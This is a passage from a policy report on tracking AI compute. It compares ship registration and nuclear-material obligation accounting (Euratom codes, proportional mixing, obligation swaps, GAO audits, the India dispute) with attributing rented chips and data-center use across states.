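The IMO has no binding rules on registration to enforce, so it has so far responded with advice and warnings. Its Assembly passed non-binding resolutions against fraudulent registration in 2019 and against the shadow fleet in 2023. In 2025 its Legal Committee was working on guidelines or best practices for registration, partly to help deal with fraud, but UNCTAD notes that these will not be mandatory either. The IMO has also begun reviewing the existing rules to find ways of preventing unlawful operations, including by substandard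 ships.

The IMO's warnings about particular registries have had a more immediate use. In May 2025 it sent its members a circular letter stating that Sint Maarten has no international ship registry, and the Tokyo MOU relied on this when it classed ships claiming to be registered there as fraudulently registered. A regional African maritime body supplied similar information about Malawi and Eswatini. Each warning came after inspectors had begun to find ships with false papers. In October 2025, Tokyo MOU members agreed to adopt measures for dealing with such ships.

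Ship registration also lacks the safeguard in ICAO's online register, where a second government has to approve each entry. A compute register could likewise require the named state to confirm each entry before other states relied on it. That would stop companies from claiming a nationality that no government had granted, but governments could still sell their nationality.

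## How do nuclear obligations follow material across borders?

Governments that export uranium attach conditions to it by treaty, and those conditions remain when the owner sells the uranium or sends it to another plant. A shipowner, by contrast, can change a vessel's nationality by moving it to another register. Several governments can also have conditions on the same uranium, whereas a ship may fly only one flag.

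Uranium usually passes through several countries on its way to a reactor. A mill near the mine turns the ore into a powder, and a conversion plant turns the powder into a compound that becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant then raises the gas's share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, and most power reactors need 3% to 5%. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel.

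Only five countries have conversion plants and only seven have commercial enrichment plants, according to the World Nuclear Association's industry report *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015). These plants mix material from many customers, so nobody can tell afterwards which mine a particular kilogram came from. Suppliers therefore needed a way to keep applying their conditions to uranium they could no longer identify.

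### Two ledgers for the same uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks depend on accounts of the nuclear material each plant holds. EU countries also belong to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has its own safeguards. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out the accounts that operators in the EU must keep.

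The Commission defines one or more material balance areas for each plant, in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The operator normally reports changes in its stock every month and measures the whole stock once a year. It must also declare any difference between its recorded and measured stock, called material unaccounted for.

These accounts list uranium under the place that holds it. If a company from outside Euratom controls a plant, the regulation makes the plant's local managers responsible for the reports.

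Obligation records are separate from IAEA safeguards records and show which governments have conditions on the material. The World Nuclear Association compares obligations to flags attached to the uranium and notes that the IAEA does not enforce them. The Euratom regulation also separates the two, requiring codes for obligations to supplier countries but not for Euratom's agreements with the IAEA.

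Suppose a plant in Germany holds 1,000 kg of uranium under Australian conditions. The safeguards accounts show 1,000 kg in Germany, and the obligation accounts show 1,000 kg under Australian conditions. If the owner moves the uranium to France, the safeguards accounts show it in France instead, but Euratom's total under Australian conditions stays the same.

Each line of an operator's report can give both a weight and an obligation code, so operators don't need two sets of reports. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), the Commission needs both because the Euratom Treaty requires it to make sure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its intended use and that Euratom keeps its promises to suppliers.

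### What a supplier can require

Governments agree these conditions in nuclear cooperation agreements. The UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024), a guide for companies, lists the usual ones:

- The importing country may use the material only for peaceful purposes.
- The material must be under IAEA safeguards.
- The importing country must account for the material and protect it against theft and sabotage.
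- It must tell the supplier about transfers and obtain the supplier's consent before sending the material on to certain third countries.

American agreements generally define peaceful use to exclude nuclear explosives, research on them and any military purpose, according to the U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Material* (2016). Some suppliers also require their consent before anyone enriches the uranium to 20% or more, or reprocesses spent fuel to separate the plutonium, both of which bring the material closer to use in a weapon. Australia has such a rule on enrichment, according to *Obligation Exchanges*, part of an Australian Senate inquiry.

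A government that imports nuclear material has accepted the supplier's conditions by treaty and agreed to keep the records, whereas the United States imposed its consent rule for exported chips unilaterally.

A Euratom plant that has signed a contract to export uranium must notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing it if the shipment exceeds one "effective kilogram". This unit gives more weight to more highly enriched material. For uranium enriched to 4%, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by 0.04², so the threshold is 625 kg. For plutonium it is 1 kg. The plant must also give notice of smaller shipments if its total to the same country may pass the threshold within 12 months. If the transfer needs a supplier's consent, the uranium may not leave until the Commission confirms that the supplier has consented.

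According to the UK guidance, the conditions last until the holder transfers the material to another party, the material becomes unusable for any nuclear activity, or the two governments agree to end them. Because a transfer can end the sender's duties, the supplier has a reason to want a say in who receives the uranium.

Foreign origin alone does not create an obligation. In 2016 the United States had no cooperation agreement with Uzbekistan or Namibia, so GAO treated uranium from them as unobligated. Kazakhstan and Russia had agreements but had sent some material that those agreements did not cover. Kazakhstan, Russia and Uzbekistan together supplied 37% of the uranium delivered to U.S. reactors in 2015, so a sizeable share may have been unobligated.

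### How an operator records an obligation

The new Euratom regulation has applied since 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Article 19 requires operators to identify obligated material by a code in their accounting records, monthly reports, annual stock listings, and notices of imports and exports. The Commission tells operators which codes to use. Britain, which ran its civil nuclear accounts under Euratom until it left, publishes its own table of codes.

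| British code | Conditions on the material |
|---|---|
| A | United States |
| C | Canada |
| D | United States and Canada |
| S | Australia |
| T | United States and Australia |
| P | Another peaceful-use clause |
| N | None of the above |

Material under code N still appears in British safeguards accounts. The absence of a supplier's conditions does not exempt it from measurement and inspection.

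The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation 2006/40/Euratom* (2006) gives operators guidance on how to record obligations in their monthly reports. Each new entry must include an obligation code, and the closing stock must show a separate figure for each code and category of material, such as natural uranium or plutonium. If an operator changes a code, it also enters the previous one so that an inspector can follow the change.

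That guidance was written for an earlier regulation but remains in use. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement by the Council and the Commission* (2025), the two institutions agreed that it would guide operators until the Commission replaces it. The new report formats apply only from October 2028.

### Mixing uranium from different suppliers

Article 19 also allows an operator to mix material under different codes, unless an agreement with a supplier forbids it. Under the proportionality principle, the operator then divides the codes according to their shares of the mixture.

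If a plant blends 600 kg of uranium under an Australian code with 400 kg of identical uranium with no code in a tank, 60% of the resulting 1,000 kg has the code. When the plant draws off 100 kg, 60 kg of that batch has the code and 40 kg does not. The tank then holds 540 kg with the code and 360 kg without it.

The operator can't declare that the 100 kg came entirely from the unobligated part, even though no test could prove otherwise. If 10 kg is lost in processing, 6 kg of the loss comes off the Australian account. Without this rule, a plant could assign every loss to the obligated uranium and reduce the quantity that the supplier's conditions cover.

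Weight is a fair basis for the shares only because the two lots are identical. For enriched uranium, the UK government bases the shares on the mass of the fissile isotope. If the 600 kg of Australian-obligated uranium contains 3% uranium-235 (18 kg) and the 400 kg of unobligated uranium contains 5% (20 kg), the blend contains 38 kg of uranium-235, and the Australian share is 18 ÷ 38, or 47%.

The Australian code would then cover about 474 kg of the blend instead of 600 kg. The blend is 3.8% uranium-235, so those 474 kg still contain 18 kg of the isotope. The rule keeps the quantity of fissile material under Australian conditions constant.

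Proportionality works alongside equivalence, the principle that any material of the same quantity and quality can carry an obligation. Once uranium loses its separate identity, the accounts track an equal amount of equivalent uranium. British guidance also requires that the physical stock in an area always match the total recorded under all its codes. If a tank holds 900 kg, the operator can't report codes for 950 kg.

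Equivalence also prevents a holder from moving an obligation from enriched uranium to the same weight of natural uranium, because the supplier's conditions would then cover less valuable material. However, the British rules let a holder enrich uranium, blend it or use it as fuel in the ordinary way, even when blending or use lowers its quality.

### Pool accounting

Tracking a code for every container would be burdensome at a plant where uranium moves constantly between tanks and machines. Article 20 of the Euratom regulation therefore lets the Commission authorise pool accounting, in which one code covers all the material in a pool, even across several material balance areas. It approves pools case by case and can withdraw approval if the operator breaks the conditions.

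In the British version of pooling, an operator removes a batch's obligation code when the batch enters the pool and records an obligation again when material leaves. The operator must always know how much material in the pool is under each obligation. Under the Euratom rules, it also sends these totals to the Commission every month in an electronic pool report.

Suppose a pool starts the month with 600 kg under the Australian code and 400 kg under none, then receives 200 kg of identical uranium under a Canadian code. The plant ships 300 kg from the pool. By proportionality, 150 kg of the shipment carries Australian conditions, 50 kg carries Canadian conditions and 100 kg carries none. At the end of the month, the ordinary inventory report shows the remaining 900 kg under the pool code, and the pool report divides it into 450 kg Australian, 150 kg Canadian and 300 kg unobligated.

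The World Nuclear Association compares a customer's uranium at such a plant to money in a bank account. The customer can withdraw the amount it is owed, but the plant does not set aside the particular uranium the customer delivered.

### Exchanging obligations without moving uranium

Sometimes a company needs uranium with one obligation code but has only uranium with another. It could have the right material shipped from another plant, or the plants holding the two materials could swap obligations and leave the uranium where it is. People in the industry call this exchange a flag swap.

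A Euratom operator must ask the Commission for permission, and since December 2025 it has had to use an electronic form. The Commission checks the criteria under the relevant cooperation agreement, which can cover the two lots' quantity, category, isotopic composition, physical and chemical form, and state, such as fresh or irradiated.

The United States records obligation exchanges in a national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. *Process for Obligation Exchanges/Swapping*, a set of training slides by Hembree and Beacom of the database's staff, describes one. A plant called F08 passes the Australian obligation on 500 kg of uranium, containing 20 kg of uranium-235, to a plant called F10. F08 files a form with the action code X, and F10 accepts by filing one with the code Y.

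The slides do not give the plants' total stocks. Suppose that F08 starts with 1,000 kg, including 800 kg under the Australian obligation, and that F10 starts with 700 kg, all unobligated. Both stocks are 4% uranium-235.

| Plant | Total stock | Australian obligation | Unobligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| F08 before | 1,000 kg | 800 kg | 200 kg |
| F08 after | 1,000 kg | 300 kg | 700 kg |
| F10 before | 700 kg | 0 kg | 700 kg |
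| F10 after | 700 kg | 500 kg | 200 kg |

No uranium has moved. The Australian obligation still covers 800 kg of uranium, containing 32 kg of uranium-235, across the two plants, and 900 kg is still unobligated. F08 can now use or sell another 500 kg without Australian conditions, while F10 must meet them for 500 kg of its stock.

F10 needs at least 500 kg of unobligated uranium of the same type to accept the obligation. If it had only 300 kg, its books would show an Australian obligation on 500 kg, but 200 kg of that would not exist. The two plants would have only 600 kg of real uranium under Australian conditions, down from 800 kg. American auditors have found such shortfalls.

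In the same training example, F08 also passes on a Canadian obligation covering 75 kg. F10 would therefore need 575 kg of unobligated stock, and it has enough.

The exchanged material must also match in quality. If F10's uranium contained only 3% uranium-235, an obligation on 500 kg would cover 15 kg of the isotope instead of 20 kg. According to the Australian Parliament, both lots must belong to the same category and contain the same amount of uranium-235, so F10 would have to place the obligation on about 667 kg. Hembree and Beacom describe a stricter American rule that requires the same quantity, isotopic composition and chemical form. The World Nuclear Association reports, however, that U.S. regulators can approve exchanges between different enrichments in advance.

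### Why companies exchange obligations, and who must agree

U.S. plants made 817 obligation exchanges between October 2003 and November 2015, according to GAO, and commercial companies made 802 of them. The total excludes exchanges between customers' accounts at the same plant, which operators do not report to the national database. About 92% involved Australian or Canadian obligations. Exchanges help suppliers because electricity companies often order uranium with particular obligations years in advance, and a supplier may have to deliver before it has received material with those obligations. Exchanges also save the cost and risk of transport.

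An exchange can also simplify a company's accounts. The Australian inquiry describes a reactor operator with several fuel elements, each containing some Australian-obligated uranium. By exchanging obligations, the operator can assign the whole Australian share to one element and track only that one. Reprocessing plants also ask customers for fuel with a single set of obligations.

Approval depends mainly on whether the exchange crosses a border. The United States, Canada and Australia have agreed in their treaties to exchanges within the United States and within Euratom, although the local authorities may still have to approve each one. An exchange between different jurisdictions needs consent from the authorities in both and from the governments whose obligations are involved. In 2015, the World Nuclear Association described such exchanges as very rare and blamed the slow procedure. According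 to Hembree and Beacom, U.S. agencies generally approve an exchange if they would have allowed the physical transfer.

Exchanging obligations can also make uranium available for weapons-related use. The U.S. Department of Energy requires unobligated uranium to fuel the reactors that produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. A plant could transfer the Australian obligation on its uranium to another plant and then supply the uranium for tritium production, because the peaceful-use condition would then apply to uranium at the other plant.

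The exchange is consistent with equivalence because it does not increase the total amount of uranium free for military use. It does not satisfy critics such as Friends of the Earth Sydney, who object to any Australian atoms reaching a weapons program. Equivalence is reasonable if the purpose is to limit quantities, since nobody can trace the atoms through a plant. But no accounting rule prevents a country that imports uranium for its power stations from saving its unobligated uranium for weapons, even if it never exchanges an obligation.

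### How obligations accumulate

Uranium can acquire obligations from each country that processes it. In an example from GAO, Australian ore becomes fuel for an American reactor. The quantities below assume 1,000 kg of natural uranium, enrichment to 4% uranium-235, depleted uranium containing 0.2% uranium-235, and no losses.

| Arrival | Material | Obligations it may have |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, for conversion | 1,000 kg natural uranium | Australia |
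| Europe, for enrichment | 1,000 kg natural uranium | Australia, Canada |
| Japan, for fabrication | 134 kg enriched uranium | Australia, Canada, Euratom |
| United States, for use | 134 kg in fuel | Australia, Canada, Euratom, Japan |

The plant in Europe also produces 866 kg of depleted uranium. Proportionality applies to by-products too, so this uranium keeps the Australian and Canadian obligations while it stays there.

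GAO offers the chain as an illustration and did not examine the treaties between the other countries, which determine the actual obligations. For example, converting the material in Canada adds a Canadian obligation only if the agreement covers material converted there or with Canadian technology.

Obligation records are a poor way to count uranium when several suppliers have obligations on the same material. If each of the four suppliers reported how much uranium in the United States was under its conditions, all four would include the same 134 kg, and their figures would add up to about 538 kg. This is harmless for consent, since each supplier can have a say, but a treaty that used such figures for a cap would count the uranium four times. Within one set of accounts, the operator avoids the problem by entering the 134 kg once, under a combined code for exactly those four suppliers.

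Stacking also gives each supplier a veto over some uses. A country that wanted to reprocess the spent fuel might need consent from several governments, most of which had never owned the uranium. The industry prefers material with few obligations partly for this reason and partly because every extra code adds paperwork.

### Obligations that come from technology

An obligation can also begin with equipment or technology instead of uranium. In 2016 Urenco, a European consortium, owned the only working enrichment plant in the United States, in New Mexico, and used its own technology there. GAO reports that the plant's enriched uranium was foreign-obligated. Uranium from an American mine, enriched there for an American electricity company, would therefore still be subject to foreign conditions.

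This is why the Department of Energy could not simply buy new uranium for tritium production from the New Mexico plant. The plant's location and its customers' nationality did not matter.

Obligations can pass to later products too. Uranium fuel in a reactor produces plutonium, because some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. British guidance applies proportionality to irradiated material. If the Australian obligation covers 60% of the uranium-235 in a reactor's fuel, and the spent fuel contains 10 kg of plutonium, the operator would record 6 kg of the plutonium under the Australian obligation, even though Australia exported no plutonium.

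The Euratom regulation requires operators to report calculated data on changes in reactor fuel by the time the fuel leaves the reactor's material balance area. Some cooperation agreements also cover material produced with obligated equipment. Plutonium produced in a reactor supplied under such an agreement could therefore carry an obligation even if the uranium it came from did not.

Derived obligations let a supplier set conditions on far more than the items it sold. If a chip supplier copied this rule, it could claim the right to set conditions on AI models trained with its chips, even after the customer had moved the models to its own country.

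Euratom's codes do not record all of these claims. The 2025 regulation covers nuclear material but not the equipment, technology and other items in the cooperation agreements. British companies report equipment and technology to the energy ministry through a separate procedure. An operator may therefore need to know the origin of its machines as well as its uranium before it can choose the correct code.

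### What the codes leave out

An obligation code shows which governments have placed conditions on nuclear material. It does not identify the owner, and the governments it lists may not include the country where the uranium was mined or processed.

Suppose a Japanese electricity company owns 200 kg of Australian-obligated uranium at a French enrichment plant. The safeguards accounts list the uranium in France, and the obligation accounts list it as subject to Australian conditions. Neither lists it under Japan. If the Japanese company sells the uranium to a Belgian company without moving it, both entries stay the same.

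The World Nuclear Association distinguishes ownership swaps from obligation swaps. In an ownership swap, two companies exchange batches of uranium, each with its location, origin and obligations. In an obligation swap, each company keeps its own uranium and they exchange only the obligation codes. An operator cannot infer the obligation code from the uranium's origin, and customs authorities may disagree about origin. Some may treat uranium mined in Namibia and converted in France as French, while Canada's may treat it as Namibian.

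Governments can learn who owns nuclear material from other records. An application for an obligation exchange in Britain must name the owner. Euratom requires brokers to keep the names of the parties to a supply contract, and the quantity, origin and destination of the material, for five years after the contract ends. These records can help an investigation, but the obligation accounts still do not total material by owner.

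The supplier also sees less detail than the plant. According to GAO, annual reports under the American arrangements with Australia, Canada and Euratom give totals for the whole United States. Australia's total would be 800 kg both before and after the exchange between F08 and F10, so the report would not show that a different plant was now responsible for most of it.

The accounts do not record who benefits from the uranium either. A reactor in one country may sell electricity to customers in another, and an enrichment plant may work for foreign companies, without any change in the obligation code. With a rented cluster, a similar code would show that state S had conditions on some of the chips, but not whether the company using them was from C or D.

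## How reliable are nuclear obligation accounts?

An obligation code protects a supplier only if the plant reporting it holds as much uranium as it reports. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed U.S. records of American material abroad in 2011 and of foreign-obligated material inside the United States in 2016. The domestic accounts were mostly accurate, but the agencies had no full account of the material abroad.

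### How the auditors tested the domestic records

Two members of Congress asked for the 2016 audit because of doubts about the national database of nuclear material. About 420 companies and government sites report to the database, which processes around a million records a year. The audit covers the period from October 2003 because the database began tracking obligations then.

The auditors compared the two plants' reports on each of the 817 exchanges and checked the exchanges against the plants' stock records. They interviewed staff at the eight commercial plants and two government sites that had made exchanges, and visited an enrichment plant and a fuel factory. This method checks records against other records, so it would miss an error that a plant had repeated in all its records.

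The paired reports agreed on material, weight and obligation code in nearly every case. In five exchanges between 2004 and 2009, the two plants reported different dates, and the database did not flag the mismatch. The Department of Energy said that a check added in 2013 had fixed this. Two other exchanges involved uranium enriched to 5.05% and 5.13%, just above the 5% limit for exchanges without special approval. Officials attributed this to rounding.

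Commercial companies made almost all of the exchanges, and USEC, an enrichment company later renamed Centrus, made the most. The yearly number of exchanges peaked at 107 in 2007 and fell to 38 in 2014. Company officials attributed the decline to weaker demand and the 2013 closure of USEC's plant in Paducah, Kentucky, which had been the only American source of new unobligated enriched uranium.

Government contractors exchanged obligations 14 times, 13 of them to empty a vault at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee. They transferred the obligations to other sites and could then move the uranium out of the vault without foreign conditions attached.

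The auditors could not count exchanges between customers' accounts at a single plant, which are not recorded in the national database, but one company told them that these happen frequently. The national accounts stay correct because an exchange does not change the plant's total under each code. It does change which customer's uranium is subject to the conditions, and this is recorded only in the plant's own books.

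### Obligations without the uranium to cover them

The audit's main criticism concerned negative obligation balances, which occur when a plant has passed on or accepted more obligations than its stock can support. GAO compares this to writing a check before the money reaches the account.

Suppose a fuel factory holds 100 kg of uranium under the Australian code. A customer's contract requires 150 kg of Australian-obligated uranium now, and the factory expects another delivery next month. It ships 150 kg under the Australian code, using 50 kg of other uranium, and its Australian balance falls to −50 kg until the delivery arrives.

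Seventeen of the 169 American facilities with obligated material had carried negative balances between their regular reconciliations of stock records with the national database. Fifteen were commercial and two belonged to the Department of Energy. Officials attributed the balances at six facilities to business practices like those of the fuel factory, and said such balances could last for months. They attributed the other 11 to reporting delays. A sender must report an exchange within one business day, but the receiver has ten days, so the database can briefly show a shortage when there is none.

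One of those 11 balances lasted much longer than ten days. A commercial plant had a negative balance of foreign-obligated enriched uranium from February 2006 to August 2007, through three reconciliations. Its staff said they had assigned too many obligations to outgoing shipments. The plant fixed the problem by taking on obligated material through an exchange with another plant.

Energy officials said that no negative balance had remained after a reconciliation since 2010. The auditors couldn't confirm this, because some of the obligation data included later revisions to the original entries. The audit also gives no quantities, so the 18-month shortage could have involved a few kilograms or many tonnes.

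Suppliers would have had little chance of noticing, because the American reports give them only national totals. In the fuel factory example, the customer has 150 kg under the Australian code and the factory has −50 kg. If the database adds these, the total is 100 kg, the same as before the shipment.

The opposite error, in which a plant accepts obligations on uranium it doesn't have, is more serious for a supplier. The Department of Energy said it would cover such a gap from the government's unobligated stock if the plant could not. But that stock fell by about 10% in one year, and the department expected it to run out between 2038 and 2041. The auditors warned that a plant might one day make an exchange that nobody could cover, which would put the United States at risk of breaking its agreements.

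### What the agencies changed

In 2016 no written rule specified when a plant could carry a negative balance. The Department of Energy said that it had no authority over shortages that arose from commercial practice before a reconciliation date, and left the matter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial plants.

In September 2017 the Department of Energy created a report on each facility's obligation balances, which officials now use every month. NRC staff put revised reporting instructions out for public comment in August 2019. The final version, from August 2020, tells plants to take special care to avoid negative balances and warns that the database will not reconcile a plant's accounts for a period until the plant's foreign obligations balance. The Department of Energy was also preparing a handbook on obligation accounting, due in 2020.

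GAO has closed all its recommendations as implemented, based on the agencies' documents and an official's account. It did not test the records again. The changes should stop another shortage from passing through three reconciliations unnoticed, but a plant can still run a shortage between reconciliations.

### American material abroad

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the public summary of a classified report, examined how well the United States, as a supplier, could account for its nuclear material abroad. The United States then had 27 nuclear cooperation agreements. GAO asked the Department of Energy and the NRC for a current list of American nuclear material abroad, with the country, site and security category, but neither agency could provide one.

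The national database records US exports of nuclear material, but not what happens to the material afterwards. It receives no regular reports on how much uranium foreign reactors have used up or how much plutonium they have produced. The people who run it told the auditors that it recorded exports accurately but that nobody should use it to estimate current stocks.

The only attempt at a full count covered highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to 20% or more and can be used in weapons. In 1992 Congress gave the NRC 90 days to report where American exports of it were and how their holders had used them. The NRC's estimates matched the holders' in 22 cases and differed in six. In eight cases the holder did not answer in time. The agencies verified the location of 1,160 kg out of an estimated 17,500 kg, or less than 7%.

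The United States had not confirmed where the other 16,340 kg was, but that doesn't mean it was missing. The estimates matched in most cases, but those cases covered little of the weight, so the largest stocks were probably among the cases that did not match or went unanswered. The NRC thought a thorough comparison could take several more months if Euratom agreed to take part, but the agencies never finished it.

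All but four of the agreements let the United States request inventory information, but the agencies did not do so systematically. They compared accounts every year with only five partners. The report on Japan was 69 pages long, while the one on Euratom was a single page because Euratom reported one total for all 27 of its member states. Officials admitted that they might not have accurate figures for the other 21 partners.

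The gap also affected plutonium. In 1995 the U.S. government estimated that plants in Europe and Japan would separate 250 tons of American-obligated plutonium over the next 10 to 20 years. The auditors concluded that the United States would not be able to identify which European countries or plants held it.

### Why the agencies rejected a full inventory

The Departments of Energy and State and the NRC disagreed with the audit. They considered annual comparisons with every partner impractical and unnecessary, and argued that IAEA safeguards already tracked nuclear material well. They also expected a full tracking system to be expensive.

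Their most convincing argument was that the parties to an agreement generally accept the same duties. If the United States and Australia reported to each other plant by plant, Australia would have to cover a few sites and the United States hundreds. Officials also worried that partners might demand access to American plants in return for letting American inspectors into theirs.

The argument about safeguards is weaker. IAEA inspectors do not record which supplier has conditions on the material they check, and the agency keeps each country's figures confidential, even from the United States. If a country sent American-obligated plutonium to a neighbour without asking the United States for consent, and both countries declared the transfer, the IAEA's accounts would balance and the United States might never learn that its consent had been required. Safeguards can show that material is not missing,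 but a right of consent also requires a record of whose consent is needed.

The agencies had not analysed the cost, and the auditors had not done a cost-benefit study. However, the database's managers told the auditors that it could already store the information if other offices and governments supplied it.

American officials needed the partner country's permission to check security at foreign sites. In 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, they found that sites met international guidelines 27 times and fell short 21 times. The outcome of the other seven visits is unknown. The United States also has the right to demand its material back if a partner without nuclear weapons tests a nuclear device or abandons IAEA safeguards, but by 2011 it had never used that right.

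According to GAO, the Department of Energy published its first inventory of American highly enriched uranium abroad in June 2013. By June 2017 it had begun a similar inventory of plutonium, which it expected to take years. American teams also visited nearly all the foreign sites with the most sensitive quantities of American material, where the host government allowed it. But by September 2016 American agencies had not created a central record of material abroad or regular reports by plant. The State Department did not seek a right of access in new agreements because it thought partners would refuse.

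A government that attaches conditions to exported chips would face the same difficulty. Without regular reports from the countries that hold the chips, it would have to trust those countries to ask for consent.

### Australia compares accounts with every partner

GAO found that Australia, which then exported about 13% of the world's uranium, compared accounts each year with every partner and reported to its parliament on the location and use of all Australian nuclear material. The American agencies called such tracking impractical. NRC officials described Australia's reporting rules as among the strictest.

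The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) runs the system. Its annual reports, including the one for 2024–25, group Australian-obligated material by type, such as natural uranium, enriched uranium and plutonium, and by broad location. They do not give a full breakdown of each country's holdings, which some partners treat as confidential. Friends of the Earth has long complained that the public can't see how much plutonium separated from Australian-obligated fuel each country has, or how much material each country's plants have recorded as unaccounted for.

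Australia has an easier task than the United States. It exports uranium but has no nuclear power stations, so it holds little foreign material and has few sites to report on in return. Its strict rules are therefore less of a burden than they would be for a country with a large nuclear industry.

A government's obligation accounts depend on its partners' records. Comparing accounts can show that two governments have recorded the same quantity, but not that each plant holds the recorded amount of uranium.

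### The dispute over India

Sales to India raise the more basic question of whether the supplier receives the figures at all. India has nuclear weapons, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps some of its nuclear plants outside IAEA safeguards. American law normally requires a country in India's position to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. In 2008 the president exempted India from this rule after the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, agreed to allow the trade.

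Canada's agreement with India came into force in 2013 and Australia's in 2015. The detailed reporting rules are in separate administrative arrangements, which the governments did not publish when the agreements took effect. Indian officials had resisted reporting to each supplier separately, arguing that IAEA inspections were enough.

John Carlson, who headed ASNO until 2010, opposed Australia's uranium agreement with India as drafted. He argued that Australia could not enforce its conditions unless India identified the uranium they covered and the plutonium that came from it. The Australian government answered that the administrative arrangement would give ASNO the information it needed, and that India could use the uranium only in plants under IAEA safeguards. Canada's government argued similarly, citing a joint committee through which Canada and India would exchange information. An Australian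 parliamentary committee advised against selling uranium until India had met several conditions, but the government brought the agreement into force anyway.

An example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a safeguarded Indian reactor uses 100 tonnes of natural uranium, 25 tonnes of it Australian, and the spent fuel contains 360 kg of plutonium. IAEA inspectors can verify the 360 kg. Under the proportionality principle, Australia's conditions would cover a quarter of it, or 90 kg. But ASNO can calculate that figure only if India reports how much Australian uranium went into this reactor and how much plutonium came out.

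The Australian government's case is reasonable if the aim is to keep the uranium out of weapons, since safeguards cover all 360 kg whoever supplied it. Carlson's objection is stronger for the other conditions. Without the 90 kg figure, Australia could not tell whether India needed its consent for a particular transfer, or how much material to ask about if India broke the agreement.

The arrangements are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they require such reports. Even a clear right to information would not show that suppliers were getting it, since the United States had that right in most of its own agreements and rarely used it. However, India has accepted some bilateral checks. Its arrangement with the United States provides for consultation visits to two plants that would reprocess American-obligated fuel.

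### Does it matter where the supplier's own uranium went?

Plants mix uranium and exchange obligations, so even perfect accounts would not show where a particular supplier's uranium went. Critics object that a government can't literally keep a promise to its voters that their country's uranium will never reach a weapon.

Defenders of the system reply that the accounts provide a more useful guarantee, that for every kilogram the supplier sold, a kilogram of the same quality stays in peaceful use. A weapons program gains nothing from having Australian atoms instead of identical ones from elsewhere, so limiting the quantity restricts it as well as limiting the origin would.

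Obligations can restrict how a country uses the uranium it holds. The American tritium program, for example, can use only unobligated uranium. By 2015 most of the low-enriched uranium in the United States was foreign-obligated, so the Department of Energy was short of suitable fuel despite a large commercial supply. In 2014 it expected its unobligated stock to last only until 2027. It later extended that date by more than a decade, partly by planning to dilute highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons.

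Obligation exchanges also help that stock last longer. Three exchanges in 2014 and 2015 preserved unobligated uranium for the reactor that makes tritium, and officials expected one or two more each year. Exchanges create no unobligated uranium, so the supply is still limited, but they give the military a larger share of it.

The defenders' reply fails if the accounts are wrong, because an obligation on uranium that a plant doesn't have keeps no uranium in peaceful use. Even if the accounts are correct, the reply fails when a country has its own unrestricted uranium and wants some for weapons. Suppose such a country mines 300 tonnes a year and needs 500 tonnes a year for its power stations.

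| | Imports 200 tonnes | Imports 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Imported uranium used in power stations | 200 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| Domestic uranium used in power stations | 300 tonnes | 0 |
| Domestic uranium left for weapons | 0 | 300 tonnes |

In both cases, every imported tonne stays in peaceful use and the supplier's accounts balance, but the larger sale frees 300 tonnes of domestic uranium for weapons. Critics of sales to India make this argument, and better tracking of the imported uranium would not prevent this.

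How much the larger import contributes to weapons production depends on how scarce domestic uranium is. If the country would have reserved 300 tonnes of domestic uranium for weapons anyway and let its power stations run short, the import gives it more electricity and no more weapons. If it would have supplied the power stations first, the import makes the weapons possible.

The problem is much smaller in a country such as Japan, which has no nuclear weapons and has accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Imports may still free domestic uranium there, but that uranium is also under safeguards, so the country would have to cheat to use it in a weapon. The defenders' reply is therefore strongest in countries where safeguards cover everything, which is also where obligations add least to protection against weapons.

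Identical chips allow the same substitution. If state S prohibited renting its 60,000 chips to companies from state C, the provider could rent a company from C the other 40,000 chips in the 100,000-chip cluster. S's accounts would show all 60,000 chips in permitted use, and the company would still have all the computing power it ordered.

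## How is rented compute attributed now, and who can see its use?

If state S bans companies from state C from using its 60,000 chips, someone has to record which racks each customer gets, and the provider usually has that record. The host government, the customer and the customer's government each have other information about the rental, which no treaty yet requires them to share. Governments that regulate rented chips set their own attribution rules, and the United States has changed its rule twice since January 2025.

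### What each party can see and stop

The host state can see the building, which needs land, permits and a lot of electricity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty and estimate, from judgement rather than tests, how easily governments could find the chips it covers. They measure sites in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. They think a site with 100,000 of them is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

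The host state also has the strongest means of stopping work, since it can send in police or disconnect the power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that local law may let a government compel companies to disclose data or change their operations. The paper is the first in a series, received funding from Google's philanthropic arm, and lists risks to the United States without measuring them. It also illustrates the limits of any host's control with the events of 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off sprinklers that caused more damage.

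An electricity meter shows the whole site's power use, but not how many customers share the site or who they are. In the 100,000-chip cluster, cutting the power to stop C's work would also stop D's and the provider's own, whereas the provider can end service to C alone.

| Party | Sees directly | Has to learn from others | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Buildings, power use, equipment entering the country | Who rents the chips and why | The whole site |
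| Provider | Accounts, payments, chips allocated, hours used | The customer's code and data, and sometimes who controls the customer | Service to one customer |
| Customer | Its own code, data and purpose | Who else uses the site | Its own work |
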